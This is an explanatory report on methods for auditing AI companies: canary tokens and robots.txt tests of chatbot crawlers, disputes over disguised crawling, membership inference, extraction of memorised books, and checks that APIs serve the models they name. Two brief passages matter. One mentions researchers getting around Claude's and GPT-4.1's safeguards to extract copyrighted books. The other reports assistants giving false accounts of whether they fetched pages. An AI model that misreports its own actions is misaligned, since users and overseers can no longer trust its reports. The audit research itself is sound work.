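Six chatbots returned text that the server had given to what looked like an ordinary browser. Kimi's answers contained tokens served to Chrome, Edge and several Chinese browsers, most of them from a single site each. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi rotates through many browser names, possibly to avoid detection. The tokens are consistent with that, but Moonshot may instead have bought the text from a supplier that disguises its crawler.

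Seiden and colleagues count ten chatbots that returned text served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Their detailed results list eleven, including Gemini and Copilot, whose owners run Google and Bing. The researchers also checked whether other bots were posing as these crawlers. Every Googlebot visit that was served one of these tokens came from Google's network. Brave doesn't publish its network, so the team searched for their own sites on Brave and found tokens in the results that had been served to the same network as those the chatbots returned.

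Blocking an AI developer's crawlers may not keep a site's text out of the developer's chatbot. Anthropic has three named bots, but Seiden and colleagues found no tokens served to any of them in Claude's answers. In the first round, Claude returned 88 tokens, covering all 20 sites, and Brave's crawler had received every one. A site that blocked all of Anthropic's bots but admitted Brave's would probably still have appeared in Claude's answers, and Anthropic would not have broken its promise that its bots obey robots.txt. To prevent this, the owner would also have to leave Brave's search results. If a chatbot's text came through Googlebot instead, a site that blocked that crawler could lose much of its audience.

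A chatbot may not need a copy of the page. According to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations new data shows why*, some AI systems take titles and short extracts from a search engine's results. A canary token outside the extract would not reach the chatbot, so the test would miss the connection.

### What happened when the sites closed

After the first round, Seiden and colleagues took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots from every page. They repeated their questions one and two weeks later, then restored all the sites and asked again.

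Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning text under both conditions, though the week-by-week results show that Solar did too, which would make thirteen. Text from the offline sites must have come from a copy somebody had stored, because there was no longer a page to fetch.

For the sites with a robots.txt file, a chatbot repeating the planted tokens doesn't prove a breach. Crawlers had been free to fetch the pages for two months before the block, and search engines had already indexed them. RFC 9309 covers fetching a page and doesn't require anyone to delete earlier copies. Nobody can tell from the tokens when a crawler fetched the text, since each visitor identity got the same tokens before and after the block.

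Granite and Nova returned text from the sites closed by robots.txt but nothing from the offline sites. If they were using stored copies, they should have been able to answer about the offline sites too. They may have fetched the closed pages live, in breach of robots.txt, or their systems may use a stored copy only while the site still responds. The server logs could settle this, because they would show a request for any live fetch. Seiden and colleagues also noticed that more crawlers' text appeared when sites were closed by robots.txt than when they were offline, and rightly say this alone doesn't establish a violation.

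Duck.ai, a chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo, returned text while the sites were open, stopped under both conditions, and resumed within a week of the sites coming back. A program that fetches pages live and obeys robots.txt would produce this pattern.

A stronger test of robots.txt would change every token when the block begins. Any new token in an answer would then have to come from a fetch made after the block. The tester could also block crawlers from the day the site opens, so that none has an earlier, permitted copy. Seiden and colleagues leave that design to future work.

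### Codes that date a copy

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) solved the dating problem by creating a new page for each trial. Between September and November 2026, they gave AI services the address of a page and asked for a code at a particular place on the page. The address contained a tag for the service, so the researchers could identify its requests whatever user agent it used. When they changed a page during a trial, its codes changed too.

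The codes looked like `TRUNC-3f9a1c0b7d2e`. Twelve random hexadecimal characters allow about 280 trillion values, so a lucky guess is practically impossible, but a developer could easily recognise and filter such codes. Seiden and colleagues' made-up towns and surnames are easier to guess but look like ordinary facts.

To test for stored copies, Chen and colleagues asked a second question about a different code on the same page. The first answer hadn't contained this code, so a correct reply without a new request to the server had to come from a stored copy of the page. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs all answered one customer's question from a copy fetched for another customer. The consumer apps ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's also reused copies across accounts, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time.

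OpenAI's answers could reflect a changed page after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. Even after OpenAI had fetched the changed page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old text. Counting requests in a log therefore doesn't show how many answers used a page, or which version they used.

The experiments also show how a token test can miss something:

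- None of the three API services returned codes placed inside a page's scripts, so a token has to be in the plain text of the page.
- On pages of 1 MB or more, xAI's service returned only the codes in the first half megabyte, although its fetcher had downloaded the whole page.
- Anthropic's service kept reporting a broken page as broken for up to 11 hours after the researchers had repaired it. A tester who lifts a block and asks again too soon could mistake this for obedience to the earlier block.

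Chen and colleagues' claim that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt" goes further than their test. Both test websites allowed every crawler on every page, so there was no rule to break. In the test, ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt, while Claude-User had read it within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether xAI's fetcher read the file, because the fetcher uses a browser's name and a request for robots.txt can't carry the tag.

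The tag made xAI's page requests identifiable. The fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks in all. In a sample of 100 requests, 62 came from internet or phone providers rather than hosting companies. Without the tag, a site owner would probably have mistaken many of these requests for visits by people at home.

### Twelve assistants and a closed page

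Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a test that did include closed pages. The trade site gave each of twelve assistants two secret addresses on the same website, one allowed by robots.txt and one disallowed. Each page contained a different reference number. A tester pasted each address into the assistant's chat and asked for a summary and the number.

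ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the closed page. The other nine assistants (Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi) did, and most reported its number. The tester gave each assistant a different web address, so visits could be traced even when they were disguised or made by another company. Copilot's request came from Diffbot, a scraping company, which identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A single question to Grok brought visits from 17 IP addresses in several countries, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' findings.

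This method gives stronger evidence about the nine assistants that fetched the closed page than about the three that didn't. If a secret address is requested and the assistant then gives the right number, that is hard to explain without a fetch. A single trial without a fetch is weak evidence that an assistant obeys robots.txt, because the attempt may have failed for another reason. For example, an assistant that ignored robots.txt but failed to open one page in five would pass a single trial 20% of the time.

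The article doesn't say when the tester added the rule to robots.txt or whether the file listed the closed addresses in full. If the tester added the rule just before the test, a fetcher might still have been using a saved copy of the file. If the file listed the full addresses, they weren't secret, because anyone can read robots.txt. Closing a folder without naming the pages in it would keep their addresses out of the file.

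ChatGPT's pass is the most doubtful result. Chen and colleagues never saw ChatGPT-User request robots.txt, and the TollBit figures that Search Engine Journal reported also cast doubt on the pass. The article reporting the test has no date, so the test may have used an earlier version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT may also have used rules that another OpenAI crawler had fetched.

Some of the nine fetches did not violate the companies' stated policies. According to Hartzer's *AI crawler directives and llms.txt*, Google exempts user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt, and Meta says its fetcher may bypass the file when a user has asked for the page. Perplexity also says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, so in this test the fetcher complied with the file more than its documentation says it does.

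Assistants' own accounts of whether they had visited a site were unreliable, so asking a chatbot can't replace checking the log. Perplexity, for example, answered that it couldn't access one page, although the log showed that its fetcher had received it.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare's customers had earlier complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they had blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. The company's engineers investigated and published their findings in August 2025. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe these steps:

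1. They bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily discover.
2. They closed the sites to all bots in robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's two declared bots.
3. They asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers about the pages.
4. They observed visits from a program calling itself Chrome on a Mac. It came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between networks.
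5. When they blocked this visitor as well, Perplexity drew on other websites and its answers became vaguer.

The last step is the most persuasive, because if answers lose detail when one visitor loses access, that visitor was probably supplying the text. A visit to a new domain by something that looks like a browser proves little by itself, since bots can find new domains through public records of website certificates. Giving each visitor different tokens, as Seiden and colleagues later did, would have linked visitors to answers more directly. Corral and colleagues don't report how many domains or questions they used, so outsiders can't judge how consistent the result was.

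Cloudflare also attributed 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day across its network to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million from Perplexity-User. It based this estimate on machine learning and network signals that it didn't publish.

Perplexity's reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), disputed the larger claim, arguing that Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's. Browserbase rents out cloud browsers, and TollBit says publishers cannot tell visitors from such services apart from ordinary people. Perplexity put its own use of Browserbase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If that is right, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic by a factor of more than 65.

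Cloudflare's estimate might also mistakenly include some visits from Comet, Perplexity's own browser. TollBit found that Comet appears to fetch pages from the user's computer while identifying itself as Chrome. Comet wouldn't easily explain the visits to the test domains, because that visitor kept changing networks.

Perplexity didn't address the test domains. Its figure for Browserbase, 45,000 requests a day, could easily include a few visits to these new websites. The reply casts doubt on how much Perplexity disguised its traffic, but it doesn't rebut the evidence that it sometimes did.

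In much of its reply, Perplexity instead defends the practice, arguing as Google does that the fetcher acts for a person who made a request. That is a reasonable objection to applying robots.txt to Perplexity-User, but a weaker defence against the charge that Perplexity used a browser's name to get past a firewall, because the sites' owners had blocked its requests as well as asking bots to stay away.

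The reply also states that on Perplexity "and all other agentic AI platforms", information fetched for a user is used immediately and not stored in massive databases for later. Chen and colleagues' results contradict this for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at least in 2026. For Perplexity, Seiden and colleagues found text from sites that had been offline for two weeks. But the sites had served that text to PerplexityBot, which builds a search index, and to Googlebot, so the finding doesn't show that Perplexity stores pages fetched by Perplexity-User.

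The same post assures customers that Cloudflare's bot-blocking tools already stop the disguised crawler. This commercial interest is a good reason to give more weight to the test on new domains, which others could repeat, than to the traffic estimate, which depends on Cloudflare's private data. Repeating the test now wouldn't settle what happened in 2025, however, because the crawler's behaviour may have changed since then, as Corral and colleagues predicted it would once they published.

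For comparison, Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped, and no other visitor followed. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and blocked the crawler instead. Liu and colleagues' result for ChatGPT-User independently supports this part of Cloudflare's account. Both tests predate OpenAI's policy change in December 2025, so they don't show how ChatGPT behaves now.

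### Reddit's test post

Reddit used a single marked post to investigate whether Perplexity was getting Reddit's text indirectly. It reportedly published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and Perplexity reportedly repeated the post's contents within hours. Reddit concluded that Perplexity was using text taken from Google's search results. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three companies that sell scraping services, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) compares the method to the marked banknotes that police use to trace stolen money.

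Seiden and colleagues gave every visitor a different text, whereas Reddit showed one text only to Google. Reddit's result is easy to understand, but it depends on no other visitor having had access to the post. If Reddit recognised Google only by its user agent, another visitor could have read the post by using the same one. The question to Perplexity also had to leave out the marked text, or Perplexity could have repeated it from the question.

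If the post did appear in Perplexity's answer, several routes could explain it:

| Route | Who fetched the post from Reddit | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| A scraping company copied Google's results and sold them | Google | Perplexity bought scraped text |
| Perplexity copied Google's results itself | Google | Perplexity was the scraper |
| Another search provider had copied Google's results | Google | Perplexity may not have known the origin |
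| Google supplied its results under a contract | Google | Nobody scraped Google |
| A crawler posed as Googlebot | The impostor | Reddit's access check failed |
| Someone with access copied the post elsewhere | Google, and possibly others | The test was contaminated |

Reddit favours the first explanation. SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer, and Reddit alleges that the three companies accessed almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Both facts, if true, make the route plausible, but they don't show how Perplexity got this particular post. Google would be better placed to find out, because it could put a different marker in the results it shows to each suspected scraper and see which marker Perplexity repeated.

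The experiment by Seiden and colleagues, who had no stake in the lawsuit, supports part of Reddit's account. In the first round, Perplexity's answers contained 16 tokens that the server had given to Googlebot and 110 that it had given to PerplexityBot. Text from Google's crawler was therefore reaching Perplexity in spring 2026, though it was a minor source in that test. The tokens don't show whether Perplexity bought the text, copied it or received it with Google's permission.

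The answer affects who is responsible, but Reddit can't get it from its server log. If Google's real crawler was the only visitor, the log would contain no requests from Perplexity or its possible suppliers, and PerplexityBot could have obeyed Reddit's robots.txt throughout.

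## Inferring what a model was trained on from its outputs

To tell whether a developer trained a model on a page, outsiders have to look for traces in the model's behaviour, because server logs and planted tokens can't show this. Only a few of their tests have a calculable error rate.

### Opt-outs without a crawler

Some training opt-outs have no separate crawler, so a site's log can look the same whether or not the company honours them. Google-Extended is one example, according to Google. Another is Apple's Applebot-Extended, which only governs how Apple may use pages Applebot has already fetched, according to PPC Land's *Apple rewrites Applebot rules to feed Siri AI*.

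Apple also lets publishers keep their text out of general-knowledge answers in Siri and Search by adding a "nosnippet" tag. A tester could check that promise by planting tokens in tagged text and looking for them in answers, but could not check the training opt-out this way.

The public learned from court testimony how far Google's opt-out from AI training extends. On May 2, 2025, Eli Collins, a vice president at the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine. He said the opt-out covers DeepMind's work but not other parts of Google, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025) reported. According to Futurism's *Permission Planted*, Collins agreed when a government lawyer asked whether the search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train on data that publishers had opted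 out, for use in search.

Publishers' opt-outs removed 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from DeepMind's training data, according to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*. The headline slightly overstates the court testimony, which established only that Google's search division was able to train on opted-out content. The testimony still changes what an outsider would have to prove, because evidence that Google's search AI had trained on an opted-out page would not contradict a promise that covers only DeepMind.

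### Scoring a text by how well a model predicts it

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues studied the problem in classifiers, including some trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. They trained a second model to recognise differences between a classifier's predictions on its training data and its predictions on other data.

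Language models allow a simpler version. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can look up the probability of the token that actually comes next and average the results into a score called the loss:

```
loss = -(1/n) * [ log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + ... + log p(token n) ]
```

If the model gives every token in a passage a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gives each one only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they were trained on. The tester therefore scores texts that the model can't have seen and sets a threshold that, say, only 1% of them fall below. The tester then counts a suspect text as training data if its loss is below that threshold.

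A text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, as a standard legal notice is. The test's 1% error rate therefore applies only if the suspect text is like the unseen ones in every way except, possibly, that the model was trained on it.

Many early tests were flawed because the texts a model had been trained on differed in date from the unseen texts they were compared with. Researchers usually took the unseen texts from after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give the example of comparing Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. The later articles mention later events, so a program can often separate the two groups without using the model at all. Once researchers removed such differences, the existing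 tests were largely ineffective.

### The missing false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that better comparison texts can't fully solve the problem. The false positive rate that matters in a dispute is the chance that the developer's model would have scored just as low on the disputed text if it had been trained without it. To measure that, an outsider would have to retrain the model without the text, probably many times. Testing the existing model on other texts is only a substitute, because a model may predict a particular text unusually well without having trained on it.

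Researchers have tried to find closer comparisons, such as texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but a result then applies only to that period. The developer may also have collected the source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspect texts was in the training data. Published cutoff dates aren't exact either, and OpenAI has acknowledged using some later material.

An author could instead compare a published work with its unpublished drafts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences between published and held-back text caused many false accusations. An author could exploit this by supplying drafts that differ more than they should. The paper proposes generating the comparison text artificially.

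Publishing a work also changes what other people write on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites that mention Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI, doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the book itself.

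*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) changes one word in a sentence, such as "house" to "cottage", to try to keep nearly everything else constant, and confirms that the new sentence appears nowhere in the training data. Two of the twelve altered famous lines turned out to be versions people had already written. Even this comparison is imperfect, according to the paper. One likely reason is that the writer's own word often fits the sentence better than its replacement, so a model may assign the original a higher probability without having seen it.

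These tests can also fail to detect training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers a developer who paraphrases texts before training on them. Paraphrasing made the tests' signals unstable, even though it preserved the texts' meaning and value for training.

### The O'Reilly books

The best-known use of membership inference against a named developer has several of these weaknesses. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 copyrighted books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media to find out whether OpenAI had trained on their paywalled parts.

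DE-COP is a multiple-choice test for whether a model was trained on a particular book. The tester shows the model a passage from the book alongside three paraphrases and asks which one is the original. Repeating the question with the options in all 24 possible orders cancels out any tendency to favor a position. The method pools the answers for many passages because a single passage provides little evidence. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) adapted DE-COP to single passages and got scores of only about 58 to 63 out of 100.

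Rosenblat and colleagues report an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen suspect book scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 0.5, and GPT-4o scored 0.82 on paywalled text. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed relatively more recognition of the publicly available samples, and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no recognition of either kind.

The uncertainty range around 0.82 is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because only five of the books came out after the training cutoff. Parts of two of those were available earlier, so GPT-4o may have trained on them. That would raise the scores of the supposedly unseen books, which would tend to hide a real effect.

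The difference in dates is a more serious flaw, because newer technical books often cover newer software, and GPT-4o may be better at recognising authentic writing on subjects it has seen more of. Zhang and colleagues had already listed DE-COP among the methods with this flaw. The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo helps only a little, because a more capable model may be better at telling an original from a paraphrase.

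*Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the datasets published with DE-COP, which contained error messages, half-finished sentences and paraphrases that were between 20% and 250% as long as the original. A model might pick out the real passage by its length alone. Rosenblat and colleagues used different books, so those particular faults don't apply to their study, but any study that uses the method has to check its paraphrases.

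Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, founded the company that published the books, so he has an interest in the result. The headline of the AI Disclosures Project's announcement, *New research reveals OpenAI's models trained on non-public copyrighted content* (2025), is also firmer than the revised paper supports. The score is a reason to investigate OpenAI's use of the books. Even a sound positive result wouldn't show where OpenAI got the text, which could have come from a pirated copy or another website that quoted it.

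### One random string out of a thousand

A publisher who prepares in advance can run a test with a known false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the design:

1. The publisher makes a list of equally plausible strings, such as 1,000 random codes.
2. It draws one at random, adds it to a page and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. After the developer releases a new model, a tester scores all 1,000 strings and ranks them from the lowest loss to the highest.

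If the developer didn't train on the published string, nothing distinguishes it from the others, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, the chance that it ranks among the top `k` of `N` strings is at most:

```
false positive rate <= k / N
```

For any model, at most `k` strings can rank in the top `k` places. The publisher drew a string at random, independently of the model, so the probability that it drew one of those is at most `k/N`. The unused strings provide the comparison, so nobody has to retrain the model or find comparable texts.

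The bound holds only if the draw is random and the string does not influence anything else on the web. A code that no human reader notices is therefore better than an invented name that people might discuss. In a dispute, the publisher should also be able to show that it fixed the list beforehand, perhaps by depositing it with a third party. Otherwise it could have chosen 999 unlikely alternatives after seeing the model.

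A single string will often leave too faint a trace to detect, but a publisher can combine many. Suppose it puts a separately drawn string on each of 100 pages. If the model wasn't trained on these pages, each string has a 50% chance of ranking in the top half of its list. The probability that 70 or more would do so by luck is about 1 in 25,000, so that result would be evidence of training even if no string ranked first.

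This design could in principle test an opt-out such as Google-Extended. A publisher could randomly choose half of its pages, close them to Google-Extended from the day they appear and leave the rest open. If strings from the open pages later ranked high in a Gemini model and those from the closed pages didn't, that would be good evidence that Google honoured the opt-out. High ranks for both groups would suggest a breach but not prove one, because Google might have obtained the closed pages' text from a site that had copied it. If neither group ranked high, the test would be inconclusive.

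### Traps, watermarks and repetition

Copyright traps apply the same idea to books and articles. The owner inserts invented sequences into a work and later checks whether a model predicts them unusually well. The 2024 proposal for traps didn't use the ranking test, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it had no bound on the false positive rate. Drawing the trap at random from a list would provide one.

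The `k/N` bound limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a trap on one obscure page may leave no measurable trace. Repeating the trap makes detection more likely, but also makes it easier for a developer to notice it or remove it along with other duplicates. The number of copies needed depends on the model, the length of the sequence and how the developer cleans its data.

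A data watermark spreads the signal across a whole text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones when writing. If a model trained on enough of this text, its own writing will contain more green words than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage that had 28 green words when about nine were expected. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

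Researchers have reported detecting a watermark with high confidence when it covers as little as 5% of the training text. A publisher could reach that share in a small dataset used to adapt an existing model, but could hardly do so in the data for a large model, where 5% of 10 trillion tokens would be 500 billion. Watermarking also requires choosing words to suit the watermark's key, which many authors would refuse to do, and it can't protect books already in print.

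### Extracting long passages

A model that writes out a long passage from a book gives stronger evidence that it was trained on that book. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce training text, and memorisation means that the model has stored that text in some form. Zhang and colleagues give a rough estimate of the chance of a false match. If a tester tries `P` prompts, and an untrained model could plausibly have answered with any of `U` different texts, the chance is about `P/U`. `U` grows enormously with each added sentence, so longer matches are less likely to be coincidences. Testers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

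Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often shorter matches mislead. They used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, and took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued word for word:

| Length of the continuation | Reproduced from training data | False positive rate from unseen passages |
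|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For short continuations, the false positive rate was about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For long ones, the only apparent false positive was a passage that turned out not to be new.

Passages quoted elsewhere are a recurring source of error, because a model can reproduce them without having been trained on the book itself. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. One of the later books, a *Hunger Games* novel, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama could have learned from many other places. The researchers had to remove such quotations before using the book as text the model hadn't been trained on.

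An extracted passage shows that the training data contained those words, but not that the developer took them from the owner's website or had the whole book. A famous speech from a novel may have come from a collection of quotations. An obscure passage or an entire chapter is less likely to have come from such a collection, but it could still have come from a pirated copy.

Memorised text may also be practically impossible to extract. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a tester could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers detected the rest because they could calculate the model's probabilities directly. At the strictest threshold they found for any of the books, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to see the passage once, which would take about 95 billion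 years at a thousand attempts a second.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried extraction on four commercial models in August and September 2025, working only from the text that the models returned. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

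| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The passages are too long to be a coincidence, and the researchers gave the models no text from the book beyond the opening words. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and every model failed at the first step.

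The percentages can't be used to rank the developers by how much they trained on books, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the test doesn't show whether it had memorised the rest. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

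### Matches of five words

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported extraction on a much larger scale. Its researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a small set of books. They gave each model plot summaries of excerpts from 81 other books and collected 100 answers per excerpt. By their main measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

That measure counts any run of five matching words. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this is far too short, and that the summaries could supply many of the matching words. If a summary says that Frodo and Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a capable model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the book. The researchers removed matches copied straight from the summary, but not words the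 model had rearranged.

Their own results support the objection. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave between 20% and 51%, although no single answer contained a matching run of more than 20 words from its excerpt. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories instead of real books, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, in a test they described as showing almost no extraction. They didn't apply the whole procedure to books published after the models' cutoffs, which would have been the decisive check.

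The study also found single passages of up to about 460 words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. It is therefore good evidence that the models had memorised parts of some books, but not that they had memorised most of them. Cooper co-wrote both extraction studies above and so has a stake in the methods, but readers can check the criticism against the study's published figures and code. The criticism matters outside the field because people involved in or considering copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the study as evidence.

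### What access each test needs

The best-calibrated tests tend to need the most access to the model:

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Membership inference by loss | The probability of every token in a text the tester supplies |
| Multiple-choice test | Text answers; token probabilities make it more precise |
| Ranking random strings | Ideally the same probabilities as for loss |
| Data watermark | A large amount of the model's own writing |
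| Extraction by prompting | Text answers |
| Measuring memorised text too unlikely to extract | Probabilities for whole passages, in practice from a model with downloadable weights |
| Extraction after fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further |

Closed APIs differ in what they return, and companies can change this between models. In 2025 Rosenblat and colleagues could get the 20 most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI's API. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. It is much less useful for a random code, because the next character will often fall outside the top 20, and the tester then has no loss to compare. OpenAI and Google also offered fine-tuning for the models tested in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

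A tester who sees only the model's text output can still rank random strings, for instance by repeatedly asking the model to choose between them. The `k/N` bound holds for any ranking method the tester fixes in advance, although a cruder method will miss more cases where the model was trained on the string. The tester has to turn off web search first, or the model might find the published string online.

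## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

The tests for training data are valid only if the API serves the model it names. If a tester queries GPT-5 through a reseller and another model answers, the result is not evidence about what OpenAI trained on. The customer sees only the answer, a model name that the provider fills in, and details such as a token count. Cheaper models answer many questions just as well, so a single answer rarely reveals a switch.

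Besides the developers, two other kinds of company sell access to models. Hosts use their own computers to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gateways and resellers pass requests on to other companies. Both can save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the one they name, in which case the false claim is theirs, not the developer's.

### What makes the name false

| What the provider does | Is the model's name false? |
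|---|---|
| Full replacement: another model answers every request | Yes |
| Partial substitution: another model answers some requests | Yes, for those requests |
| Compression: the provider stores the model's weights with fewer bits | Only if it promised a particular precision |
| Changed settings: the same weights run with different randomness, hidden instructions or length limits | No, though the change can break other promises |

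Compression, also called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that only two of nine hosts disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers. One of the two, Together.ai, disclosed quantization. If a host sells "Llama 3 70B" without stating a precision, a tester who detects compression will struggle to show that the host made a false statement.

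An API that serves a different model from the one it names is mislabeled even if the substitute is as good or better. A researcher who pays for Gemini 2.0 Flash and gets Gemini 2.5 Flash will publish results attributed to the wrong model.

### Asking the model and checking its scores

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put such questions to four open-weight models and their compressed versions, 500 times each. The models gave at most their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. They answered direct questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to call itself Llama. The three models that weren't Llama usually did so when instructed.

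Testers can instead give the API a standard exam, called a benchmark, and compare its score with the published one. This can expose a much weaker model but usually misses a compressed version of the named model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the compressed version scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A low score may also come from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words and which providers don't always disclose.

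Cai and colleagues also trained programs to recognise a model by its writing style. In earlier work, the same method had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used it to tell a model from its compressed version, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each token. A tester with a trusted copy of the model can run the same text through it and compare the two sets of probabilities. If the gap is larger than differences in hardware and software would cause, the API is probably running different weights.

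When an API's outputs differ from those of the model it names, it is hard to know how much of the difference hardware and software can explain. Cai and colleagues found that one model's token probabilities varied between types of graphics chip and between software versions. They also compared APIs' answers with those of local copies, setting both to always choose the most likely token. Across 100 prompts, no API's answers matched the local ones exactly. They still consider token probabilities the strongest signal available without special hardware, but not accurate enough to rely on.

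The test also needs the provider's help. In March 2025 Anthropic's and Amazon Bedrock's APIs returned no probabilities at all.

### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues developed a test that needs only text. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The test measures the gap between them with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

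```
MMD = average k(R, R') + average k(A, A') - 2 * average k(R, A)
```

`R` and `R'` are two reference answers to a prompt, and `A` and `A'` are two answers from the API. The similarity `k` is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If the API serves the reference model with the same settings, its answers should resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble one another, and the three terms cancel on average.

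Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and an animal. The trusted copy answers "red fox" three times, and the API answers "red cat", "blue fox" and "blue cat". Counting each word as a token, the reference answers match one another in 2 positions. The API's answers match one another in 0.67 positions on average, and they match the reference answers in 0.67 as well:

```
MMD = 2 + 0.67 - 2 * 0.67 = 1.33
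```

To judge whether 1.33 is unusually large, the tester recalculates the value for each of the ten ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three. Only the real division gives a value this high, so identical models would produce such a result 1 time in 10. Even these very different answers would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold, and the tester would need to collect more.

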